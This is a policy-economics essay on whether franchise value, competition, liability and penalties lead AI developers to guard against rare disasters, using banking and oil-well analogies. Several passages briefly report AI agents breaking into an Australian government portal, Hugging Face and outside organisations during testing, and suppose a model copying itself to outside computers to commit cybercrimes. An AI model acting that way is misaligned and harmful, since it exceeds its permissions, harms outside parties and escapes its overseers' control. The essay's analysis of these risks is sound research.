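Here k is the amount of safety data the client collects, and n is the amount the provider collects. The cost if the model never caused accidents is a, b sets how expensive accidents are, and β sets how quickly more data prevents them. Because ρ is less than 1, the provider's general data helps a client less than data the client collects for its own business.

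A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. The client counts all of this business as a gain, but much of it only moves from one firm to another within the industry. Tsoy finds that competing clients therefore invest more in safety than they would if they jointly maximised the industry's profit.

This differs from the claim that more competition brings more safety. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to clients that sell moderately similar products (γ = 0.5, with β = 1) and do most of the safety training themselves. The safety level is k + n^ρ, scaled so that two competing clients choose 100.

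| Number of clients | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level each client chooses | 100 | 83 | 67 |
| Safety level that maximises industry profit | 87 | 54 | 33 |

As more firms enter a market, each sells less and so gains less by preventing accidents. Each firm therefore spends less on safety, but the level of spending that would maximise industry profit falls even faster. Competing firms can therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, and still become less careful as new rivals arrive. Competition also becomes fiercer as products become more alike, but in that case firms invest less in safety at first and then more once the products are very similar.

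### What the provider gains from safety

In Tsoy's model, the provider resembles a frontier developer. Its safety training helps every client, but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. If the provider can bargain for half of its clients' gains, clients pay a flat subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it collects only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry, as long as clients still do some training themselves. Tsoy concludes that the provider may underinvest, even though it may have so many clients that it invests enough for them to stop training the model themselves.

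Tsoy also sketches an extension of the model to several providers. Clients negotiate lower fees by threatening to switch, but the providers invest as much in safety as before. This result requires switching to be costly, because otherwise the providers would undercut each other until they earned nothing. The franchise value argument would predict that lower profits make providers less careful, but it doesn't apply here because no accident in the model can close a provider's business.

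The extension also seems to assume that each provider keeps as many clients as before. In the main model, a provider has more reason to invest when it has more clients, since one round of training helps them all. If two providers shared one provider's clients equally, each would collect a quarter as much safety data under the assumptions above. Dividing the industry could therefore reduce care even if no one was racing.

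### Frequent errors and rare disasters

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophes and covers only everyday errors, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice, which become less common with more training data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains why competition may push developers to prevent everyday errors but not catastrophes. Developers have a commercial reason to prevent frequent accidents. For example, a developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, because unreliable answers discourage firms from using AI for important work. Preventing a rare disaster brings no such reliable advantage, and the work may take too long to pay off for a company in a race.

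Customers can learn little about rare disasters from experience. Suppose one developer's chatbot gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 100 conversations and a rival's does so in 2 of every 100. A business that handles 10,000 conversations a month would see about 100 harmful answers from the first and 200 from the second. Now suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and its rival has a 2 in 1,000 chance. The safer developer has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster and the riskier one has a 98 percent chance, so customers would almost certainly see no difference between them in that time.

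Customers also have less reason to pay for safety when the victims are strangers. In one of Trout's examples, a model copies itself to outside computers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. The developer hasn't released the model yet, so no customer has had a chance to reject it.

As evidence that developers neglect rare disasters, Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning experts, 70 percent thought safety research should get more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, a common problem.

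This evidence suggests that developers may be doing too little about disasters. It doesn't suggest that competition is the reason, because it doesn't compare developers facing strong competition with those facing little. Trout also describes overconfident founders and managers who think mainly about the next few years. They could neglect rare disasters even in a company with no rivals.

### What the disagreement turns on

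The models reach different conclusions partly because they make different assumptions about what happens after an accident.

| | Hellmann and colleagues, on banks | Tsoy, on AI | Gan, on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The owners up to their stake, then the deposit insurer | The client firms | The developers, with harm to outsiders left out |
| Whether an accident ends the business | Yes | No | Yes |
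| Whether future profits are secure | Competition reduces them | They play no part | Partly, but the prize depends on speed |
| What a rival's accident does | Nothing | Helps, by raising the rival's costs | Ruins every developer |

When clients bear the loss, they can pay the provider to prevent it. Tsoy finds that moving some of the clients' existing liability to the provider wouldn't change how much anyone invests in safety, because the provider would charge higher fees. Outsiders have no contract with the provider, so they can't bargain for more care this way.

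The risk of losing some customers after an accident gives a developer a reason to prevent everyday errors, even if the accident would leave it in business. Franchise value adds to this reason only if an accident would end the business and some of the lost profits were secure ones that the developer could have kept without hurrying. Even then, a developer has less reason to be careful if a rival's disaster could ruin it anyway.

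## What changes when outsiders bear the loss

The worst harm from an AI disaster could fall on people who own no part of the developer and buy nothing from it. The comparison with banks can still hold, because bank failures also hurt outsiders, including the deposit insurer and firms that have to find another lender. Franchise value makes bank owners careful because they would lose their own business if they gambled and failed, even if other people would lose more.

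Franchise value could therefore restrain an AI developer as well. But the restraint grows with the firm's value, and the harm could be many times larger than that value.

### How the outside losses compare

Bank owners already ignore the losses that fall on others. In the first banking example, a failed risky loan cost the owners 20, including the franchise, and cost the deposit insurer 25. If the failed loan had repaid 20 instead of 70, the insurer would have lost 75, but the owners would have made the same choice.

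Outsiders' losses can be much larger relative to the owners' losses in AI than in banking. The insurer in the example loses only a little more than the owners do, and its loss is limited because a bank's creditors can't lose more than the bank owes them, which here is 95. Losses from an AI disaster have no such limit, because the victims never chose how much to put at risk.

Banks can also cause harm that far exceeds their debts, since a panic can spread to other banks and a shortage of credit can cause a recession. But that usually requires the failure of a very large bank or of many banks at once. $5 trillion of harm from a single AI developer would be about thirty times the $160 billion cost of the whole savings and loan crisis, without adjusting for inflation.

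### When a developer would hold back

No published work seems to state the condition under which franchise value would restrain an AI developer, but the banking argument can be extended to give one. Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend several months testing it first. Releasing it now brings the owners an extra gain of g, but raises the chance of a disaster by p. If a disaster happens, the owners lose A, the other assets and insurance that courts can reach. There is also a chance s that the disaster ends the business, in which case they lose its franchise value, V. The early release therefore costs them p(sV + A) on average, and they hold back if

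g ≤ p(sV + A).

If the disaster would cause harm H, society would want the developer to hold back whenever g ≤ pH. The developer's own condition for holding back doesn't include H.

In the invented example below, A is $20 billion and the harm is $5 trillion. The last two columns give the largest added chance of disaster that the developer and society, respectively, would accept.

| | g | V | s | Developer's limit | Society's limit |
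|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disaster always ends the business | $2 billion | $500 billion | 1 | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| A disaster ends it one time in five | $2 billion | $500 billion | 0.2 | 1.7% | 0.04% |
| Twice the franchise value | $2 billion | $1,000 billion | 1 | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| Twice the franchise value and twice the gain | $4 billion | $1,000 billion | 1 | 0.39% | 0.08% |

Even if a disaster would certainly end its business, the developer accepts almost ten times as much risk as society would. At the highest risk it would accept, it imposes about $19 billion of harm on average to gain $2 billion. This limit applies to each decision separately, so a developer that added a 0.3 percent chance of disaster with each of twenty releases would have an almost 6 percent chance of causing at least one.

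The developer accepts far more risk if it expects to stay in business afterwards. Whether it can stay in business depends on how governments, courts and customers would react. Doubling the franchise value about halves the risk the developer will accept, but only if the gain from an early release stays the same. If market power doubles both, the developer accepts as much risk as before, just as a larger contested market made no difference in the earlier example.

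Franchise value works better as a restraint when the harm is about as large as the firm. If the disaster would do $500 billion of harm, society's limit in the first case rises to 0.4 percent, almost the same as the developer's. A much smaller accident is less likely to end the business, so the owners would disregard most of the franchise value when weighing that risk. For a $5 trillion disaster, the owners' limit would match society's only if they had about $5 trillion of their own at stake and were sure to lose it.

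These figures are calculated as if g were the whole benefit of an early release. Society should accept more risk if customers gain a lot from having the model sooner, and less if g is mostly business taken from rivals. The condition also includes only the owners' money, so founders who care about strangers or fear for their own lives would be more careful than it implies.

The $20 billion may overstate what the owners would lose in court, because victims have to show that the developer caused their losses. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, this is likely to be difficult when the harm comes from many AI systems interacting. Insurance gives the owners a reason to be careful only if the insurer charges more when they take more risk.

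### The judgment-proof problem

If we leave out franchise value, the condition describes a familiar problem in the economics of accidents. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and might then spend too little on safety, because it would never have to pay for most of the damage.

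In Shavell's model, a firm chooses how much to spend on care, x, which reduces the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm of H, the best level of care for society minimises

x + p(x)H.

A firm with assets of only y pays at most y after an accident. If it wants to minimise its expected cost, it therefore minimises x + p(x)y, where x is its spending on care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. When the law makes firms pay for every accident they cause, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and richer firms take more.

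The AI developer in the example would accept any added risk below 10 percent if it had only its $20 billion of reachable assets to lose. Its franchise value lowers that limit to 0.38 percent if a disaster would certainly end the business, or to 1.7 percent if a disaster would have a one in five chance of ending it. So franchise value could make a judgment-proof firm far more careful and still leave it much less careful than society would want.

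The legal rule also affects whether firms take care. Suppose a precaution costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10 to 5 percent. It prevents $5,000 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. An owner who has only $30,000 and must pay for any accident saves just $1,500 on average by taking it, and so won't. But if the owner has to pay only when careless, taking the precaution removes the whole liability, which averages $3,000, so the owner takes it. Shavell shows that this kind of rule, known as negligence, can lead firms to take proper care even when they couldn't pay for all the harm. It works only if courts can tell what proper care would have been, which may be hard with a new kind of AI model.

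Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the owner with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses the owner would otherwise never pay. Shavell finds that a firm concerned only with its average profit wouldn't buy any insurance.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an opposing effect that encourages firms to take more care. If an accident bankrupts a firm, the money it spent on care would have gone to the victims anyway, so care costs the owners less than its price. If the chance of an accident is 5 percent, each dollar spent on care costs them 95 cents on average. For a disaster with a chance of 1 in 1,000, it costs them 99.9 cents, so the effect does almost nothing to make firms more careful about rare disasters.

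### Texas oil and gas wells

The best evidence that firms respond to how much they could lose comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a law that made it harder for oil and gas producers there to escape environmental costs through bankruptcy. Producers are supposed to plug their wells when they finish with them, but some go out of business first and leave "orphan" wells, which can leak methane and pollute groundwater.

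Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* puts the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, though the estimate depends on strong assumptions. At least 40 percent of Texas producers took in less than that in a year.

The new law required every producer to deposit assets with the state or buy a surety bond, an insurer's promise to pay environmental costs if the producer went out of business. Insurers charged more to producers with weak finances or bad safety records. The state legislature passed the law in June 2001, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

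Because the dates were staggered, Boomhower could compare firms that already needed a bond with firms that didn't yet. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) explains that a firm's renewal date depended on when it had first applied for a licence, so firms couldn't choose to comply late. Firms with different renewal months also had similar output and numbers of leases, the sites where they produced oil or gas.

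Many small producers left the industry when the law took effect, but large ones did not. The table gives the share of producers that left in each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of producer | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All producers | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

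In Boomhower's main estimates, the law raised the share of producers leaving by about 5 to 7 percentage points. Among the smallest 80 percent of firms, output fell by about 5 percent when they had to get a bond. Licence renewals in the years before and after had no measurable effect on output, so it is unlikely that something else about renewal caused the drop.

Environmental damage fell as well.

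| | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | −65% |
| Violations of water protection rules per lease | −25% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% |

Blowouts are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well. The results for blowouts and orphan wells are less certain than those for exits and output, because they mainly compare Texas before and after the law. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had a similar industry but no such change in its law. In that comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 percent, and the estimate for orphan wells hardly changed. Texas changed other oil and gas rules at about the same time, but most of those changes were procedural.

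A chart in the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, shows that small producers broke the water rules less often after the law, while large producers broke them about as often as before. Shavell's theory predicts this if the large firms could already pay for the damage they might do. But small firms may not have become much more careful, because some of the worst offenders left the industry and most of the production that small firms gave up went to larger firms with better records.

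### Support from other cases

North Dakota also raised its bond requirements for oil producers. *Effects of Stricter Environmental Regulations on Resource Development* compares the state with Montana and finds no measurable effect on total drilling or output. As in Texas, the firms that reacted were those with the least to lose. These smaller operators produced less, and some left.

Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. Boomhower describes research by Alberini and Austin, who found fewer toxic accidents in states that made firms pay for them even when the firms hadn't been careless, except among the smallest firms. Ringleb and Wiggins argued that small firms became more common in dangerous American industries during the 1970s, as courts grew tougher on hazards such as exposure to carcinogens at work. Boomhower warns that these studies compared firms of different sizes or in different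 states or industries, and those firms may also have differed in skill or experience.

If Ringleb and Wiggins are right, tougher liability can move dangerous work into firms that have little to lose. A large company can do this by hiring a small contractor for the riskiest jobs. An AI developer could similarly protect its main business by putting a dangerous project into a separate company with few assets, unless courts or regulators held the parent responsible.

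Something similar has happened to ageing oil wells in Texas. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that well-funded companies drill wells and sell them on as profits fall, until the wells reach small operators who can't afford to plug them. The bonds are now far too small to cover plugging, which costs $20,000 to $40,000 per well. A fixed sum gives less protection as the cost of the damage rises.

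### Large firms and rare disasters

The Texas study is good evidence that firms behave differently when they have to pay for harm to outsiders. It is weaker evidence about AI disasters, partly because an orphan well isn't really an accident. Every well needs plugging eventually, so small producers were avoiding a predictable bill. Blowouts are more like AI accidents, but Boomhower couldn't reliably match them to individual firms, so we can't tell whether they declined most among the producers that previously had the least to lose.

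Large oil producers can also spread their risks. Accidents at different wells are mostly independent, so a firm with a thousand wells can pay for damage at one with income from the others. A frontier developer may depend on a few models even if it has millions of customers, and one disaster could cost more than the company is worth. Shavell notes that harmful drugs, explosions and radioactive leaks could exhaust the assets of even large enterprises.

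In 2025, Trout considered which AI companies could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in assets and could easily have paid. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't have. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, but investors had valued it at $300 billion that March, so it might have been able to raise the money.

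Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash. The condition above gives a similar answer. If a disaster would certainly end the business, raising A from $20 billion to $80 billion lowers the developer's limit only from 0.38 to 0.34 percent, because the franchise is worth much more than either amount. But Trout chose $20 billion because insurers could cover it, not as an estimate of what a disaster would cost. A $5 trillion disaster would make all of these companies judgment-proof.

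Some evidence comes from companies large enough to borrow from investors. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, studied the 2008 Apex Oil court decision, which made it harder for companies to shed certain clean-up duties in bankruptcy. Affected companies' bonds fell in price, and banks charged these companies more for loans. A later version, *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, reports that the effects were nationwide, although the court covered only part of the country. Lenders evidently took the new liability seriously, and it gave them a reason to press companies near bankruptcy to pollute less. But these duties concerned known pollutants, whose costs lenders could estimate much better than the cost of an unprecedented disaster.

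None of these cases isolates the effect of future profits. Trout cites studies of airlines and other businesses, which found that firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more injuries at work. This could be because firms with less to lose are less careful, but it could also be because firms that are short of money can't afford safety.

The evidence on whether market power protects outsiders is no clearer. Trout describes a 1986 study by Farber and Martin, which found that firms in industries with fewer competitors invested more in controlling pollution. A 2016 study of competition and toxic releases by Simon and Prince contradicted that finding.

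## Whether an accident would cost an AI developer its business

The banking argument relies on the closure rule, under which a bank's owners lose their franchise once the bank can't pay its debts. AI developers face no equivalent rule. After a serious accident, whether the owners kept the business would depend on courts, customers, employees and politicians. In the condition for restraint, s is the chance that the owners would lose the business. Halving s weakens the restraint as much as halving the franchise value would.

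### Why the closure rule has to be strict

Suarez (1994), in *Closure Rules, Market Power and Risk-Taking in a Dynamic Model*, describes a bank whose owners choose each year how much to borrow, how much of their own money to put in and how much risk to take. If they choose as well as they can, the bank is worth

v = Π + Φv/(1 + r)

to them. Here Π is the year's expected profit, r is the interest rate, and Φ is the chance that the bank can still pay its debts at the end of the year. The authorities close any bank that can't, so the owners receive the future profits in the second term only with probability Φ.

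If competition has removed all the bank's rents, v is zero and the threat of closure has no effect, so the owners take as much risk as the regulator allows. If v is above a critical level, they take none.

Suarez then changes one detail, so that the authorities let the owners of an insolvent bank keep their charter if they pay in the missing money. Supervisors may like this arrangement because it spares them from sorting out the failure themselves. But Suarez proves that under it, unless the bank has a great deal of market power, its owners take the most risk they can, however high the capital requirement.

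Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90, its owners have put in 10, and its franchise is worth 15. The owners can keep the 100 safe, which leaves them with 25 (their 10 plus the franchise), or make a bet that gains 20 with probability 0.5, loses 15 with probability 0.4 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. The bet loses 1 on average.

| What the owners have after the bet | Gains 20 | Loses 15 | Loses 50 | Average |
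|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities close an insolvent bank | 45 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Owners may pay the shortfall and keep the bank | 45 | 10 | 0 | 26.5 |
| Government pays the shortfall and owners keep the bank | 45 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

Under the strict rule, the owners turn the bet down. If they are allowed to pay the shortfall, the bet becomes worth making, because after a loss of 15 they can keep a franchise worth 15 by paying only another 5. After a loss of 50, they would still give up the bank and leave the deposit insurer to cover the other 40. A government rescue makes the bet even more attractive.

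The exception for market power arises because the owners will always pay any shortfall if the franchise is worth more than everything the bank owes. They then bear every loss themselves and gain nothing by gambling.

Most companies outside banking face something like the relaxed rule. A company that harms someone pays damages and stays in business, and its investors lose it only if the damages exceed what it is worth. Suppose an AI developer with a franchise worth $500 billion and another $20 billion of assets and insurance causes $50 billion of harm. If the victims win in court, the owners lose $50 billion and keep the business. A strict closure rule would have cost them $520 billion for the same accident. If the harm were $5 trillion, the owners would lose everything under either rule, as long as the courts held the company responsible. A closure rule would therefore add most to the owners'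 caution about accidents that do serious harm, but less than the company is worth.

Such a rule would also be harder to write for AI than for banking. A bank inspector can compare a bank's debts with its assets, but an AI developer may still be solvent after an accident that harmed thousands of people outside the company. Someone would have to decide how much harm was enough to trigger the rule and whether the developer had caused it.

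### What the law can take away

AI developers in the European Union and the United States don't need anything like a banking charter, so regulators have none to revoke. The closest power is in the EU, where *Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may also ask for safety measures if its own evaluation raises a serious concern about risks to the whole Union.

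These powers cover one model in one market, so a developer that lost access to Europe could still sell elsewhere, and could presumably return with a safer model. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, may talk to the developer before the Commission makes any request. If the developer offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is a sensible way to remove a danger quickly, but it also resembles Suarez's relaxed rule, since a developer that can expect to repair its mistakes and stay in business has less reason to avoid them.

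The Act backs these requests with fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request to withdraw one. The fine depends partly on how serious the breach was, but the cap does not rise with the harm caused.

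American penalties are much smaller. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the state's law on frontier AI, caps penalties at $1 million per violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Violations include failing to publish a safety plan, failing to follow it, making false statements about it and not reporting a serious incident. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as one of more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, a thousand times the maximum penalty. An analysis for the California Legislature records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million.

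New York made a similar cut. Amendments lowered the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original sums, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect in January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that it gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, broad powers to make and enforce rules.

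The table compares these sums with the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected his company to be earning by the end of 2025.

| | Maximum penalty | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 11 days |
| California, per violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
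| New York, later violations | $3 million | 79 minutes |

Even the European fine would hardly affect the decision to release a risky model. If the franchise is worth $500 billion, each additional percentage point in the chance of losing it after a disaster costs the owners $5 billion on average, more than eight times the fine. A permanent ban from the European market could matter far more than the fine, since it would cost the owners $50 billion if a tenth of the franchise value came from customers there.

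A developer can face lawsuits from victims as well as penalties under California's law, which leaves the developer's duties under other laws in place. The penalties mainly enforce openness, and a developer that reports its incidents promptly makes it easier for others to hold it to account.

Stronger federal rules were still being drafted in the autumn of 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Senate negotiators to give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. An earlier House draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A power to block models would give the American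 government something closer to a closure rule, but it would apply to the product and leave the company in its owners' hands.

### What followed the incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, when it wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

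The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as aggregated statistics and said the agent had not seen any individual's medical records. He was angrier about the delay. The government set up an inquiry, which was to examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that the company's chief strategy officer apologised to members of parliament in October and described new internal controls.

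In November the government announced a dedicated AI regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", including on companies that are slow to report incidents. It plans to pass the legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer reporters who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

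The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit it if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The offence would work like the negligence rule that Shavell studied, which can make even a judgment-proof firm careful if courts can tell what proper care is.

European regulators have moved slowly too. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests under the Act, the Commission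 asked about outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments the models can't escape.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were studying the replies. The Commission may not have a case, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

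If the exemption holds, the EU's strongest penalties may not apply to some of the accidents that matter most, because a dangerous model can do harm before its developer releases it. The rule for closing banks has no such gap, since it applies whether a bank lost its money on ordinary loans or on an experiment.

None of these incidents did enough damage to test whether a disaster would end a developer's business. In Australia, a breach with minor effects led to an apology, an inquiry and plans for a new regulator, so a breach that killed people would surely bring a much harsher response. It is more worrying for the argument that OpenAI took almost two months to record the Medicare breach and almost three to report it. Suarez's bank faces an inspection every year, but a developer has less reason to fear for its future if it expects that nobody will notice an accident or trace it back to the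 company. A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but investigators might struggle to trace it to the developer responsible.

### How a developer could lose everything

Lawsuits could be as bad for a company's owners as closure, even if the company kept running. In an American bankruptcy, creditors are normally paid before shareholders, and accident victims with a valid claim are creditors. If the victims' claims exceed what the company is worth, they can end up owning the business, leaving the shareholders with nothing.

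In practice, shareholders sometimes keep more than this. PG&E, a Californian electricity and gas company, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 because of claims over wildfires that its equipment had started. When it emerged the next year, its old shareholders still owned part of it. California needed the company's power lines, and the state wanted a quick settlement. BP had more money and did not need bankruptcy after Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig it was leasing, exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. It paid more than $60 billion and is still one of the world's largest oil companies.

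Customers who lose trust in a company can ruin it before the courts reach a final decision. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when the US government charged it in 2002 with obstructing an investigation into Enron, a client that had collapsed. Clients left in large numbers, and after its conviction the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm was left by then. Losing trust probably hurt Andersen more than it would hurt an oil company, whose customers rarely care who drilled the oil. An auditor sells little besides its reputation, and Andersen's clients had four large rivals to choose from.

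An AI developer probably falls somewhere between the two. A hospital or bank that relies on a model for sensitive work would have good reason to drop a developer whose model had just caused a disaster. Switching would be easy only if a rival offered a similar model and the customer had not built too much of its own software around the old one.

Employees can also leave, and a developer depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom its rivals would like to hire. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. This shows how quickly a developer could lose its staff, but those employees were defending Altman against the board. It is less clear whether employees would leave because of an accident, particularly if much of their wealth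 was in the company's shares and they hoped to save it.

### Who would rescue a developer

Governments may prefer to keep a large developer in business after an accident. Hospitals, banks and public agencies could depend on its models by then, and shutting the models down might do further damage. Suarez describes the same problem with banks that governments consider too big to fail. Supervisors don't apply the closure rule to these banks, which have the most to lose from it, because they fear what a failure would do to the financial system. This frees the owners to take more risk.

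In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee could help the company finance its data centres. She soon wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five major developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that other companies would carry on the work if it failed.

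This argument was about a company that runs out of money, and a guarantee of that kind would mainly protect its lenders. It could still increase the danger, because lenders who expect the government to repay them have little reason to limit what a developer borrows. In the model of Martynova and colleagues, a profitable bank makes a larger gamble by borrowing more.

Altman had come closer to discussing accidents in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. He expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort for AI, but not to write insurance policies as it does for nuclear power. If the government compensates the victims of a disaster, the owners may still lose their company. They avoid this loss only if the payment also settles what the company owes the victims, as in the last row of the betting example.

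Sacks's refusal is somewhat credible because he gave a reason for it. If four similar companies can take over a failed developer's customers, the government loses little by letting it fail. The US Defense Department had also spread its dependence across several developers in July 2025, when it gave contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But a promise not to rescue anyone is easy to make before a crisis. The government rescued AIG in 2008 even though it had not promised to beforehand.

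By the same reasoning, market power might not make AI developers more careful. Suppose a developer with several close rivals has a $300 billion franchise and would have a 50% chance of losing it after a disaster, an expected loss of $150 billion. If its rivals fell behind, the franchise might grow to $600 billion, but the government would also find it much harder to do without the company. If that reduced the chance of losing the franchise to 20%, the expected loss would fall to $120 billion, and the developer would have less reason to be careful than before.

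For large banks, Suarez proposed that a regulator take over any bank that failed the solvency test, whatever its size, and pay the owners only what its net worth would fetch in a liquidation, with nothing for the franchise. The regulator could then sell the bank as a going concern and use the proceeds to cover some of the cost of the rescue. A government could treat an AI developer the same way after a disaster, so that customers kept the service while shareholders lost their investment. The government would need to have this legal power before the disaster, and it would need a buyer able to run the models more safely than the old owners had.

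## Whether AI developers have secure profits to protect

At November 2026 valuations, the owners of OpenAI or Anthropic would lose more than $1 trillion if an accident ended their business. How much reason this gives owners to be careful depends on why investors value the company so highly. Investors may expect its customers to keep paying for years, and owners can protect those steady profits by being careful. Or investors may think the company might win a much larger market that hardly exists yet. That market may go to whichever company gets there first, so a company that slows down to be careful could lose it.

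### Two companies with the same price

Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion. Most of the first developer's value comes from customers who will stay no matter how late its next model arrives, while most of the second's comes from its chance of winning a future market. As in the earlier example, testing a model before release cuts the chance of a business-ending accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. While a developer tests, rivals take a tenth of the value that depends on releasing early.

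| $ billion | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of secure profits | 900 | 100 |
| Value of the chance to win a future market | 100 | 900 |
| Average value if it releases now | 970 | 970 |
| Average value if it tests first | 980.1 | 900.9 |

The first developer gains about $10 billion by testing, while the second loses about $69 billion. An accident would cost the owners of either company the same amount, so the difference comes entirely from the cost of waiting. With these figures, a developer tests only if about four-fifths or more of its value is secure. We can't tell from its share price alone whether it will test, just as we can't tell from Tobin's q how much of a bank's value comes from loyal depositors and how much from hopes of rapid growth.

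### Why a developer that is behind may gamble

The insolvent thrifts of the 1980s gambled because their owners had almost nothing left to lose. A solvent AI developer can be in a similar position if its owners expect to lose the market to a competitor. Suppose the winner would be worth $500 billion and the loser $20 billion, and that rushing raises a developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that leaves its owners with nothing.

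| | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning at its present pace | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of winning if it rushes and avoids disaster | 95% | 25% |
| Average value at its present pace | $452 billion | $116 billion |
| Average value if it rushes | $428 billion | $126 billion |

If nothing goes wrong, the leader and the laggard each gain $24 billion on average by rushing. The leader still holds back because it has far more to lose in a disaster. It would rush only if the risk of disaster were below about 5 percent, while the laggard would accept a risk of up to 17 percent.

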